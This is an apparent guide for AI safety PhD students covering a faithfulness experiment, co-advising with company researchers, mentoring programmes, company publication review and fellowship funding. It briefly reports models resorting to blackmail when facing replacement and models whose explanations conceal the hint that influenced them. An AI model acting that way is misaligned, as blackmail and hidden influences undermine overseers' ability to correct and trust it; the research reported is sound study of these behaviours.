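Suppose the faithfulness student joins the translation lab and proposes the trivia experiment. The professor says no, because the grant pays for translation. The student asks what would happen if the money came from elsewhere, and the professor hesitates, then says the paper might be hard to publish. The professor has no strong view on AI risk. The two obstacles the student now knows of are funding and publication, rather than doubt about whether the work is important.

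Until Christmas the student works on a translation project with a postdoc and spends five hours a week reading papers on faithfulness. At an hour and a half per paper, that is enough time for 40 papers in twelve weeks. In January the student writes a two-page proposal for the version with the client's note and sends it to a safety researcher at another university. The researcher likes the method but objects that choosing a word, unlike carrying out a long plan, takes hardly any reasoning.

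The professor allows two weeks for a pilot in February. Without the note, the model uses the client's wrong word in 8 of 200 translations. With the note, it does so in 68, and 45 of those 68 explanations don't mention the note. The professor immediately sees that about eight of the 68 would probably have contained the word anyway, so their explanations may be accurate without mentioning the note. Even if all eight are among the 45, 37 of the other 60 explanations omit the note. The professor asks for repeated runs and a comparison with an irrelevant note.

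In March the student brings three recent conference papers on faithfulness, and the professor stops worrying about publication. The professor asks the funder whether the study fits the grant. The funder accepts tests of translation explanations but not trivia questions, so the student drops the trivia. The student first submits the translation paper to a conference in May, then starts the full faithfulness study in June and submits it at the end of September. The safety researcher reads a draft each month during the full study.

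They then write a one-page plan. The student will spend three days a week on faithfulness and two on the grant's remaining translation work. The professor will judge methods and writing, and the safety researcher will judge whether each new question matters. They set a review for 1 March. By then the student must have repeated the result on two larger models and designed a test in which the model has to reason through several steps, to address the objection the safety researcher raised in January. If the test can't be done within the grant, they will look for other funding or make faithfulness one chapter of a translation thesis. If the student can't accept either, they will discuss a change of advisor.

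## Co-advising with researchers at companies and nonprofits

The safety researcher who read the faithfulness student's drafts had no official role in the degree. Someone who helps in this way is an external mentor, while a co-advisor supervises the thesis in a formal role that the university records. Many people who could do either job work at AI companies or at nonprofits such as Redwood Research. They can offer knowledge and equipment that a translation lab lacks, but a company may want a say in what the student publishes.

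### Six ways to involve an outside researcher

The university awards the degree, so its committee or examiners always decide whether the thesis passes. The table lists the arrangements from most to least formal and gives their usual terms, which a contract can change.

| Arrangement | Outsider's say over the thesis | Who pays the student | Who owns the results | Letter from the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
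| Recorded co-advisor | Supervises it, and votes where the university allows | University or advisor's grant | Student or university, under the university's rules | Yes, after years of contact |
| Outside committee member | One vote | University or advisor's grant | Student or university, under the university's rules | Possible, but based mostly on the finished thesis |
| Industrial PhD run jointly with a company | Supervises part of it | University, company or both | Whatever the university and company agree | Yes |
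| Internship | None | Company, during the internship | Usually the company | Yes, from the intern's manager |
| Mentoring programme | None | Programme, while it lasts | Depends on the programme's terms | Yes, from the mentor |
| Informal co-authorship | None | Nobody new | The authors or their employers | Only if the co-author knows the student well |

Serving on a student's committee takes less of a researcher's time than co-advising, but not everyone qualifies. Stanford requires committee members to have a PhD, which excludes safety researchers who went into industry without one. Oxford bars recent collaborators from serving as examiners, so a student may have to choose between working with a researcher and having them examine the thesis.

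A mentor's letter helps most when the student has few other credentials. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, written by someone who joined MATS with no PhD, no formal research experience and no first-author papers at leading conferences, advises people in that position to put their time into the project, because a good reference from the mentor will help them far more than early job applications. The reference matters less for people who are already somewhat established. A PhD student with two papers is closer to the second group, but may still need a letter from someone who can vouch for their judgment about risk.

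### ELLIS and other joint PhDs

The ELLIS PhD Program, run by a European network of machine learning researchers, requires every student to have two supervisors. It doesn't employ students, fund them or grant degrees. According to ELLIS's *Guidelines for the PhD Admission Process*, students must also be admitted to the main advisor's university and follow its rules, and an advisor's offer may depend on getting outside funding.

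On the ELLIS industry track, the second supervisor works at a company's research lab. The student spends at least half their time at the university and at least six months with the company, either in one block or spread out, for example as two days a week. The university and company decide who owns any intellectual property, and ELLIS claims none. Both supervisors must work in Europe, wherever the company has its headquarters, so a researcher at Google DeepMind's London office could qualify but one in California could not.

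The company supervisor must also belong to the ELLIS network, which probably excludes many safety researchers. The academic track has a similar membership rule and normally requires a second university in another country. A safety nonprofit is neither a university nor a company lab, so a student who wants a co-advisor from one would have to ask ELLIS whether the nonprofit qualifies or use the university's ordinary procedure.

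Students have some time to find the second supervisor. In the round that ended in 2026, advisors confirmed accepted offers by 1 May, and students had until 15 September to submit a letter of intent signed by themselves and both supervisors. A student starting in a lab with no interest in safety could therefore spend the summer looking for a co-advisor who is interested in it. According to ELLIS's *PhD & Postdoc Program Details*, students already doing a PhD with a senior member of the network can join by nomination at any time of year.

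Applications to the ELLIS PhD programme for entry in 2027 closed on 31 October 2026, with interviews due in January and February (ELLIS 2025). The programme lists safety among about forty research areas. It admitted 121 students from 2,111 completed applications in the previous round (ELLIS 2026). Of its roughly 500 students, 13 per cent are on the industry track. That is about 65 students across all of machine learning, only some of whom can be working on safety.

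UK Centres for Doctoral Training often have partner organisations too, but their commitments vary widely. A partner might pay part of a studentship, host a placement or supply a second supervisor. Others may only have written a letter supporting the centre's bid. An applicant can ask the centre to name a current student whom the partner supervises, then ask that student how often they meet the partner's supervisor.

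### Internships and mentoring programmes during the degree

An internship is simpler to arrange because the company hires the student for a few months and the university mostly just has to allow it. But the university may set conditions if the student wants to use the results in the thesis. Boston University permits internships that the programme and advisor approve. Its policy for part-time PhD students with outside jobs requires dissertation research to meet academic norms of freedom, openness and transparency, which would be difficult if the company kept a chapter confidential.

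Mentoring programmes are open to enrolled students as well as people with no university post. MATS offers mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations. Its next programme runs for twelve weeks from 19 January 2027, in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a commitment of 40 hours a week, which would take up a whole term of a PhD. MATS may reduce this to 20 hours a week for exceptionally strong candidates with other serious responsibilities. The reduced commitment totals 240 hours, about the same as working five hours a week for a year.

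Someone who needs a J-1 visa to enter the US can take part in MATS for 20 hours a week only remotely or from the UK, and MATS doesn't provide visa support for London. Students already on a student visa should check that it allows paid work outside the university.

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. *What I like about MATS and research management* gives a lower default of 30 minutes a week, spent entirely on the research, while research managers provide the rest of the support. At these rates, a fellow would get 6 to 12 hours over twelve weeks. This is a useful addition to a PhD but well below Gleave's minimum of about 26 hours a year, so the student still needs regular meetings with the advisor. Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 or 12 months, remotely if the mentor agrees, and recently about 80 per cent of those who applied were accepted.

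The Anthropic Fellows Program is harder to combine with a degree because it takes four months of full-time work. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page advertises it alongside other fellowships for graduate students, but an enrolled student would need leave or the advisor's consent. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65 per cent have published work from the fellowship. Mentors propose projects, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. A student whose thesis question is already fixed may find that none of the projects fits.

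Neither programme publishes how many of its fellows were PhD students during the fellowship. The nearest figure comes from *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, which covers a cohort of 36. By December 2024, 22 per cent of the cohort were pursuing a PhD, but some may have started it after MATS.

### How often companies appear on safety papers

The conference count described earlier is indirect evidence of how much company researchers work with outsiders. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers accepted since 2019 but led 42 of them, so other organisations led the other 65. OpenAI appears on 74 papers and Anthropic on 51. MATS led 48, more than any other organisation.

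The figure of 48 for MATS isn't comparable with the 42 for Google DeepMind. A paper counts as led by a company only if the company's own authors led the work, but it counts towards MATS even if the programme appears only in the acknowledgements. A paper by a MATS fellow and a Google DeepMind mentor would probably be among both MATS's 48 and Google DeepMind's 107.

A company's name on a paper doesn't prove that anyone there mentored a student. The company author might be an equal collaborator, a professor with a second job, a former student who joined the company before the paper came out, or someone who earned authorship by running one large experiment. The count also leaves out mentors who commented on drafts without becoming authors. But even if a researcher at Google DeepMind mentored a student on every one of those 65 papers, that would be under 3 per cent of the safety papers at the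 main conferences, so company mentors may not be easy to find.

### What an outside mentor adds

Computing power is the easiest gain to measure. MATS gives fellows in technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for it. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month, or about $60,000 over four months, which is more than the largest of the Thinking Machines grants described earlier. A student who wants to train models would benefit much more from this than the student running the faithfulness experiment, who needs only a few thousand short answers from existing models and could manage on far less.

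Access to a company's unreleased models is less certain than many students expect. According to the University of Chicago's page, Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces. Transformer found that access varies even within companies, and that some employees reported having little more access than academics. Before accepting a company mentor to gain access to the company's models, a student should ask exactly which ones they could use. A student studying faithfulness might want access to a model's full written reasoning, since some companies show users only a summary.

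A safety researcher can also help the student get better at judging what is important. In a testimonial on a mentor's website, one former MATS participant said this was the main way they had grown, and credited frequent discussions with another researcher who mentored them there. The testimonial may not be representative, since mentors are unlikely to post complaints on their own websites.

In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey of former participants in the MATS programme, 63 per cent had met a research collaborator through the programme, and 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. The second figure is less relevant to PhD students, who would probably have published something anyway. The most common type of publication was also a post on LessWrong, an online forum, and few thesis committees would count one.

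### Publication review, confidentiality and divided instructions

The most serious drawback of working with a company is that it may review papers before its staff can publish them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, the employee said, and researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. This is one anonymous person's account of one company, but it suggests that review can limit a student's choice of projects before anyone has written a paper, because a mentor may never propose one that the company might not approve.

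Companies publish some unflattering results. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Anthropic now cites that work as an example of what its fellows do. A student could ask a prospective mentor which paper last embarrassed the mentor's employer and how long it took to publish.

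Review can extend to personal writing as well as research papers. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he showed his personal blog post about the move to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) doesn't suggest that either organisation changed anything. But Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker, so even if a student chooses a mentor outside the companies, someone may still want to see a draft first.

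Confidentiality causes trouble even when everyone wants to publish. If the student working on faithfulness signs an agreement not to disclose how the company's model works, their advisor, the translation professor, may be unable to see the data. The student would then get the company's help but lose the advisor's most useful help, which is checking the baselines and noticing mistakes.

Two supervisors can also make competing demands on a student's time. The mentor might ask for a test of the company's newest model in the same week that the professor wants an old experiment repeated with more random seeds. ELLIS limits this problem by reserving at least half the student's time for the university, but informal arrangements have no such rule, so the student may try to do both.

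### When mentors leave

Company mentors can leave suddenly. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' systems. A mentor who leaves may still have time to read drafts but will lose access to the former employer's models.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, which is close to the faithfulness student's subject. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that they didn't believe their dealings with outsiders had exceeded the mandates of their jobs. They said that colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had previously been normal, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with external safety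 organisations.

The letter gives only the researchers' side. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, an outside student mentored by one of the three could have lost that mentor in a day, and the remaining staff might have been nervous about taking over. A student with a company mentor should therefore ask the mentor what the company's written rules on outside collaboration allow, and treat the arrangement as risky if the mentor doesn't know.

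### Whether to work with frontier companies at all

Some people think that safety-minded researchers should stay away from frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. In October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He argued that safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that there are real reasons to stay, above all much better information and resources. He also has a stake, since he was inviting readers to join efforts such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

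Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, makes a similar argument from his experience on a safety team. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, is more concerned about universities, arguing that as companies hire away professors and students, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build.

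Others see more value in being close to the companies. Carlsmith, who had led research on risks from advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. Even after being fired, Korbak and colleagues argued for more cooperation between companies and outsiders. They think companies' safety staff see risks before anyone else and need outside experts to work out how to address them. Company projects can also affect products quickly. Anthropic says one fellow's method for responding to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) became a key part of the protections on its released models.

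Bengio and Benton were writing about employees, but a student with a company mentor stays at a university and can end the arrangement more easily. Their argument applies more strongly if the student expects the mentorship to lead to a job. Over 35 per cent of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company full-time. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) reports hearing that some people apply to safety fellowships mainly to get into a frontier company quickly, and sees a "huge premium" on mentors who work at one. He thinks this is part of a general pull towards cooperating with the companies, which also makes junior researchers too cautious about criticising them.

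Douglas offers impressions rather than data, and there are counterexamples. Alan Chan and Sam Manning have written papers with top researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, yet they publicly criticised companies for often failing to deploy safeguards on models used internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*, Fortune). A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warned of catastrophe, and important staff still at the company endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

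These critics had established careers, though. A third-year student who needs a recommendation letter from a company mentor has much more to lose, so Douglas's worry seems most serious for the people this kind of mentoring attracts.

The thesis topic should probably determine where the co-advisor works. For a study of how to measure faithfulness, a company mentor's knowledge is very useful and the conflict of interest is small. If the thesis asks whether companies' safety claims are true, the student would do better with a mentor at a university or a nonprofit. But a nonprofit may not be independent of the companies either. Transformer points out that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and nonprofits that test models may need the companies to give them access.

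### Finding a mentor and agreeing on terms

The student should first work out what the advisor can't provide. If the student only needs an opinion on whether the research question matters, an hour every few weeks with an external mentor is enough, without a contract. If the thesis depends on a company's data or models, the university should be involved from the start.

The student should tell the advisor about the plan before telling any outsider. Some professors restrict co-advising, and the grant that pays the student may limit who can own the results. For the faithfulness student, the translation professor might also prefer a mentor who can explain the safety literature to the whole lab.

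*How to do a PhD in AI Safety*, written by a PhD student, says cold emails can be effective if they show a strong understanding of the recipient's work. It recommends preparing for any new project by answering plain questions, such as what the project is trying to do, who would care if it worked, how long it would take and how anyone could check its progress. Those answers would make a good one-page attachment to the email. The guide also suggests writing an agenda for every meeting that a busy person attends as a favour to the student, and sending notes afterwards.

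A trial of about six weeks on one small task shows whether the mentor answers messages and whether the two supervisors agree about the work. During the trial, the mentor can ask their employer whether staff may advise an outside student and whether the company must review papers the mentor co-authors with the student. If everyone wants to continue, the student, advisor and mentor can write the terms on one page. The wording in the table is an invented example for the faithfulness student.

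| Clause | Example wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "The mentor advises on the two faithfulness chapters. The professor has the last word on the thesis." | Conflicting instructions |
| Meeting times | "The student and mentor meet for an hour every two weeks. All three of us meet once a term." | A mentor who slowly stops replying |
| Authorship | "The student is first author on papers from the thesis. The mentor is an author on papers they contribute to substantially." | An argument just before a deadline |
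| Right to publish | "The company has 30 days to identify confidential information or security risks. It can't change the conclusions. If it doesn't reply, the student may submit." | A review with no end date |
| Data and model access | "The student may use the model until June 2028 and keep the results for the thesis. The professor and examiners may see the data." | A chapter that nobody can check |
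| If someone leaves | "The company names a second contact now and continues access for six months. The mentor writes a reference before leaving." | A project that ends with the mentor's job |

A mentor can promise their own time, but usually can't promise access to a model or limit the company's review. Someone with authority at the company has to agree to those terms, and the university's contracts office will normally want to negotiate them. This can take months, so it's a mistake to start collecting company data after only a friendly conversation.

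If the student uses only public models, most of this is unnecessary. The mentor's employer may still want to review a paper with the mentor's name on it. Leaving the mentor off the author list would avoid the delay of a review, but would be dishonest if the mentor had contributed enough to be an author.

### When a company delays a paper

Suppose the faithfulness student has 42 months of funding and a mentor at an AI company who arranges access to the full reasoning of an unreleased model. The student finds that the model conceals its use of hints more often than public models do. The paper on this finding is the centre of the thesis, and the draft is ready at the start of month 33. The main conferences have deadlines at the end of months 34, 38 and 42.

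The mentor likes the paper, but the company plans to release the model soon and asks for time to review the paper. Nobody had agreed on a time limit for the review. The company finally approves the paper in month 39, with small changes. The student has missed two deadlines and submits in month 42, just as the funding ends. The conference's decision arrives about three months later, while the student is applying for jobs with their most important paper still unpublished.

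The thesis may not need an accepted paper, since many universities let students submit unpublished chapters. But the student can't show examiners confidential results without the company's permission, and the university will normally make the thesis public. If the company had still been reviewing the paper in month 42, the student might have had to remove the chapter, ask the university to delay releasing the thesis, or look for funding to extend the PhD.

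Suppose instead that the three had agreed to the 30-day clause and the student had also run the experiment on two public models from the beginning. On day 25, the company objects to publishing anything about its unreleased model. The student removes that model's results, submits the rest at the end of month 34 and has a decision by month 38. The paper is less striking without the worst result, but other researchers can repeat everything in it. The results for the company's model can go into a second paper after its release.

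The extra experiments take the student about six weeks and save eight months if the company causes a delay. Counting time alone, they are worth doing if the chance of such a delay is above roughly one in five. A student near the end of their funding should do them even if a delay is less likely, because they could lose the chapter to a delay in month 34, while six weeks of extra experiments in the second year would only be a nuisance.

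## Fellowships for safety PhDs: what they pay and what they require

Portable funding belongs to the student, who therefore doesn't have to work on an advisor's grant in return for a stipend. The advisor still keeps most other powers over the student. The best-known fellowship for PhDs on catastrophic AI risk isn't taking applications in autumn 2026, so many students who start in 2027 will have to rely on an advisor's grant and supplement it with a smaller award.

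### What changes when the student brings the money

How much a fellowship saves an advisor depends on which costs the university already covers. At the University of Rochester Medical Center, the school pays a basic science student's tuition throughout and the stipend for the first 12 months. The advisor pays the stipend and health insurance from the second year on. At a stipend of $40,000 a year, a student who finishes in five years costs the advisor $160,000 plus insurance. If the student arrives with that money, the advisor can agree to a project that no grant covers.

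A student on a fellowship can also turn down work on the professor's grants. If the professor needs another round of experiments for the translation grant, a student who studies faithfulness can decline without risking next month's stipend. The student may still help, since the professor could reasonably expect something in return for an hour of advice a week.

Portable funding also makes it easier to change advisors. Caltech's *Change of Advisor Request* (2023) requires students to state whether the new advisor will provide stipend support, and a student with portable funding doesn't need that support. But some fellowships are more portable than others. Under the University of Texas at Austin's *Requirements and Stipulations for Fellows*, a fellow who transfers to another institution loses the university's support. Holders of the US government's NSF Graduate Research Fellowship may change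 their field of study after the first year, according to Georgia Tech, but only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents can hold one. Before accepting an award, a student should ask what happens to it if they change topic, advisor or university.

No fellowship pays for careful feedback or a good reference letter, and the advisor keeps whatever role the university gives them in approving the thesis. Universities also require doctoral students to have an advisor, so a student can't use five years of funding unless a professor agrees to advise them.

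A student on a fellowship could get less attention from their advisor. A professor whose grant report depends on a student's experiment has a selfish reason to read the draft, and that reason disappears when a fellowship pays for the work instead. This is a guess based on incentives, but a student can reduce the risk by agreeing on regular meetings with the advisor before applying.

### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

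The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety pays tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*. Fellows also get $10,000 for research expenses such as travel and computing. The institute refunds shortlisted applicants' fees for applying to up to five PhD programmes.

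The $40,000 is probably a ceiling. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes the institute as covering the stipend of the student's programme up to that amount. Chen and Jin, two fellows from the class of 2022, quoted similar terms when they recommended the fellowship for the 2023 round, and added that the institute adjusts the stipend to local conditions in other countries. For that round, the institute also promised shortlisted applicants a session on research groups suited to safety work, information that students otherwise have to gather themselves.

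To qualify, research must address existential catastrophe, which permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, for example through extinction. A student can analyse the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and what research could prevent it. Technical research also qualifies if it could help make the risk extremely low. The institute's examples include interpretability that helps predict catastrophic behaviour in new situations, objectives that don't reward an AI system for deceiving its overseers, and protection of advanced AI from cyberattacks. Work on preventing self-driving car crashes or making AI systems more competent in general qualifies only as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk.

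The faithfulness student's experiment with the client's note would fail this test if the proposal stopped at translation. It might pass if the student explained how the method would extend to models that carry out long plans and what developers would do differently after reading the result. The untenured advisor discouraged the conceptual analysis of when a model has to write out its reasoning, but that analysis fits the definition more easily.

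Granted AI's *FLI AI Safety Grants* reproduces the rules of the last call. All of a student's advisors must confirm to the institute that they will support the student's work on existential safety, but first-year students who haven't settled on an advisor need confirmation from only one professor. If a fellow changes advisors, the money continues only once the new advisor has confirmed too. Fellows must also take part in yearly workshops and submit a progress report of about one page each summer.

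Applicants already doing a PhD had to explain why their existing funding didn't allow the research. Together, these rules favour a student whose advisor is willing to supervise safety work but can't pay for it, such as a translation professor who would agree if the stipend came from elsewhere. They don't help a student whose advisor thinks the problem is unimportant, because that advisor couldn't honestly give the required signature.

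Fellows must also make a pledge about working for companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence without pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute counts Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among these companies. Fellows agree that if they take a job at one within two years of completing the fellowship, they will donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity that they and the institute both accept. They also confirm that they know the institute considers it a net negative for humanity when a fellow goes to work for such a company, even on its safety team.

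A former fellow who earned $300,000 a year at one of them would have to give away $150,000 a year. The pledge has no stated end date, so it's unclear whether the donations stop after two years or last as long as the job. The pledge also doesn't mention internships or company mentors during the PhD. A student should get written answers on both points before signing.

The pledge doesn't interfere with the plans of someone who wants to become a professor, but it makes the fellowship a poor choice for someone who hopes to join a company's safety team. The institute wants a research community free of financial conflicts of interest, and people who share Bengio's view of frontier companies will probably approve of the pledge. Those who think companies' safety teams do some of the most useful work will expect it to drive away good applicants.

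Applications are closed for now, and the last deadline was 21 November 2025. The institute says it has paused the programme to reassess its direction and has no timeline for a decision. The pause also affects its sister programme, described in Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*. In March 2026 Buterin, who had given the institute a large sum in cryptocurrency in 2021, publicly explained how his approach to AI risk differs from the institute's, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*. The institute has not linked the pause to this disagreement.

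### Other awards and how far they travel

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* accepts applications until 20 December 2026. Fellows get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 a year for wellbeing and productivity, and small grants for equipment. The fellowship does not pay tuition or a living stipend. It lasts a year, and fellows can extend it if they keep working on cooperative AI and the foundation has funding.

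The Cooperative AI Foundation used to pay much more. In its first round, in 2024, it offered tuition and up to $40,000 a year for living costs, so a student with a $25,000 stipend could get another $15,000. For 2026 it chose 14 fellows from 240 applications, and only those it ranked in the top 1 per cent got money for living costs, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. One of the 14 already held an NSF Graduate Research Fellowship, which suggests that students can combine the two.

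The award funds only research on cooperation problems that involve AI. These usually include several AI systems, preferably with different goals, but one 2026 fellow studies how AI can help groups of people deliberate. The foundation generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person, which rules out the trivia experiment. The faithfulness student could instead plant a hint in a negotiation between two models acting for different clients, then check whether each model's explanation to its client includes what changed its offer. An advisor outside safety need not be an obstacle, since the 2026 fellows' advisors include researchers in game theory, cognitive science and human-computer interaction.

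Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* suits students who need a stipend now, because it considers applications all year and aims to review them within six weeks. It pays for graduate study in any country. The proposal and personal statement are limited to 250 words each. Coefficient Giving prefers people who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose existing funding restricts their research focus or requires teaching. The faithfulness student on a translation grant fits this preference. Recipients must report other income and any change in their enrolment, and Coefficient Giving may then change the grant.

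One recipient, Cecil Abungu, is using such a grant for a PhD on law and AI at Cambridge. He thinks he would probably have had to take on other work to pay for the degree without the grant.

Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, the same funder ran a fellowship much like Buterin's. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, announced that it would cover tuition and fees and provide a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research expenses each year, for up to five years. Open Philanthropy chose eight fellows from more than 175 applicants in 2019 and four from 397 in 2021. Its grants list shows funding for classes from 2018 to 2022 and none since.

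In the US and Canada, Google pays $85,000 a year for up to two years to PhD students who have finished their coursework. Boston University allocates $70,000 of this to tuition and fees, leaving $15,000 for living costs, travel and equipment. If the programme's stipend is $40,000, at least $25,000 a year has to come from another source.

Students can't apply to Google themselves. Each university nominates up to four, and at least one recommendation letter must come from the thesis advisor, so an unenthusiastic advisor can ruin the application. Google makes no claim on fellows' intellectual property unless they also do an internship there. AI safety falls within one of the programme's eleven research areas. In November, Google named 148 new fellows in 38 countries across all of those areas (Rojas, 2026, *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research*).

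Some companies fund a student in a particular lab. Mace AI, a security company in Miami, is paying for a doctoral student to work on interpretability and safety in Chirag Agarwal's lab at the University of Virginia, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*. The funding covers the 2026–27 academic year and Mace AI can renew it, but a student who left the lab would presumably lose it. In a UK Centre for Doctoral Training, the centre pays the stipend, so a student can change supervisors without finding a new one, but would usually lose the place by moving to another university.

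Other programmes called fellowships don't fund a degree at all, such as the five-month one that OpenAI (2026) is running until February 2027.

| Source | What it pays | After a change of advisor | Open in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin fellowship | Tuition, fees, stipend up to $40,000 a year, $10,000 for research | Continues if the new advisor confirms support | No, paused |
| Cooperative AI fellowship | $7,600 a year and small equipment grants | Probably continues if the topic still fits | Yes, until 20 December |
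| Coefficient Giving career funding | Depends on the applicant's budget | Student reports any change in enrolment | Yes, all year |
| Google fellowship, US and Canada | $85,000 a year for up to two years | Ask Google and the university | No |
| UK Centre for Doctoral Training | Stipend and fees, usually for four years | Continues within the centre | Depends on the centre |
| Mace AI place at Virginia | One student for one year, renewable | Presumably ends | Ask the lab |

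### Can a funder rely on an advisor's promise?

The best-argued criticism of the Buterin rules comes from the online discussion under yams, Jones and colleagues' *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (2024). One participant with grant money to give out suggested funding more PhDs in which students explore without a fixed plan. A critic replied that this would work only for people who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their advisor.

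The critic thought it reasonable, even necessary, for the institute to ask for an advisor's confirmation, but still considered the rule a major problem. A professor who promises support gains a student funded by someone else, and the institute may never find out if the professor later nudges that student towards publishable work. The critic knew roughly a dozen of the professors on the institute's list at least slightly, and guessed that only one or two of them would happily support exploratory students. Another participant went through the list and would have recommended three or four, provided they agreed at the start that the student could explore and would need few or no publications.

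The critic also objected to requiring a technical specification of the project in the research statement, because nobody can specify a new approach to alignment before finding it. The institute's definition of eligible research is broader than this requirement suggests, since it includes arguing that existing lists of technical problems are misguided. Still, an applicant with only a hunch would have trouble competing with one who can describe an experiment.

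The participant with grant money doubted that unconditional stipends were the answer, because young researchers might waste them without mentoring, useful feedback and, for some projects, access to advanced models. The critics replied that a professor with the wrong priorities may be worse than no professor. One of them thought that a PhD could make sense for a student as a rare source of stable money, but that funding one seemed "nuts" if the funder wanted new approaches.

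The evidence from past fellows gives each side some support. The institute listed 17 fellows in October 2026, six of them at Berkeley, which has three of the fourteen safety groups described earlier. An advisor's promise is easier to believe there than in a translation lab, so we can learn little from the Berkeley fellows about professors who have never supervised safety work. No funder mentioned here publishes how often advisors kept their promises.

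The papers the institute highlights are mostly surveys, benchmarks and experiments on language models, which fits the critic's complaint about specifications. But it lists papers for only five of the 17, and it may prefer to show work that readers recognise. Some fellows had more theoretical plans. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, five members of the 2022 class also held Buterin fellowships, and the two funders split the cost equally. One of the five, Johannes Treutlein, planned both theory and experiments, and another, Erik Jenner, had worked on the theory of reward functions. No list includes the exploratory applicants whom the institute turned down.

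Open Philanthropy's fellows had a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable. Two in the 2022 class worked with David Krueger, whom both critics considered one of the better choices on the institute's list. Daniel Kunin, at Stanford, used ideas from physics to study how neural networks learn, which is less obviously connected to catastrophic risk. A funder that lets fellows choose their research will end up paying for some work like this. Adam Gleave, then in his fifth year, was also in the 2022 class, so his favourable account of what a student can do under a hands-off advisor draws partly on his experience as a student with his own funding.

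We can't tell from past Buterin fellows whether funding works without mentoring, because all of them had to have advisors. Coefficient Giving's profiles of people it has funded include a suggestive case. Bryce Cai got a grant to spend several months on introductory safety projects, mostly alone, but dropped the plan when the nonprofit SecureBio offered an internship, which turned into a job. This is weak evidence because funders choose which success stories to publish, but Cai evidently preferred working with other people to having free time.

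At least two of the eight Buterin fellows from 2022, Zhijing Jin at Toronto and Stephen Casper at Harvard, have become professors and can now supervise safety students themselves. They might well have become professors without the fellowship.

Funders could discourage advisors from giving the confirmation lightly, for example by asking fellows in confidence each summer how often they met their advisor and whether the advisor asked for other work. A student can get some of the same protection by asking the advisor to confirm specific commitments, such as meeting for an hour each week and letting the student spend the first year on faithfulness even if it produces no paper. A professor who only wants a student they don't have to fund may hesitate to agree to this.

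### Two five-year budgets

Suppose the faithfulness student has a stipend of $40,000 a year at a US university. Tuition and fees average $30,000 a year, and conferences and computing cost $7,000. As at Rochester, the university normally pays tuition and the first year's stipend, and the advisor pays the stipend after that. The first budget uses the Buterin terms and counts the $10,000 research fund once, although the institute may mean it to be yearly. The second uses the Cooperative AI terms and assumes the foundation renews the award every year.

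| Cost over five years | Amount | Who pays with full funding | Who pays with a top-up only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend, first year | $40,000 | Fellowship | University |
| Stipend, years two to five | $160,000 | Fellowship | Advisor's grants |
| Tuition and fees | $150,000 | Fellowship | University |
| Conferences and computing | $35,000 | Fellowship $10,000, advisor $25,000 | Fellowship |
| Wellbeing and productivity | $3,000 | Student | Fellowship |
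| **Fellowship's share** | | **$360,000** | **$38,000** |
| **Advisor's share** | | **$25,000** | **$160,000** |
| **University's share** | | **$0** | **$190,000** |

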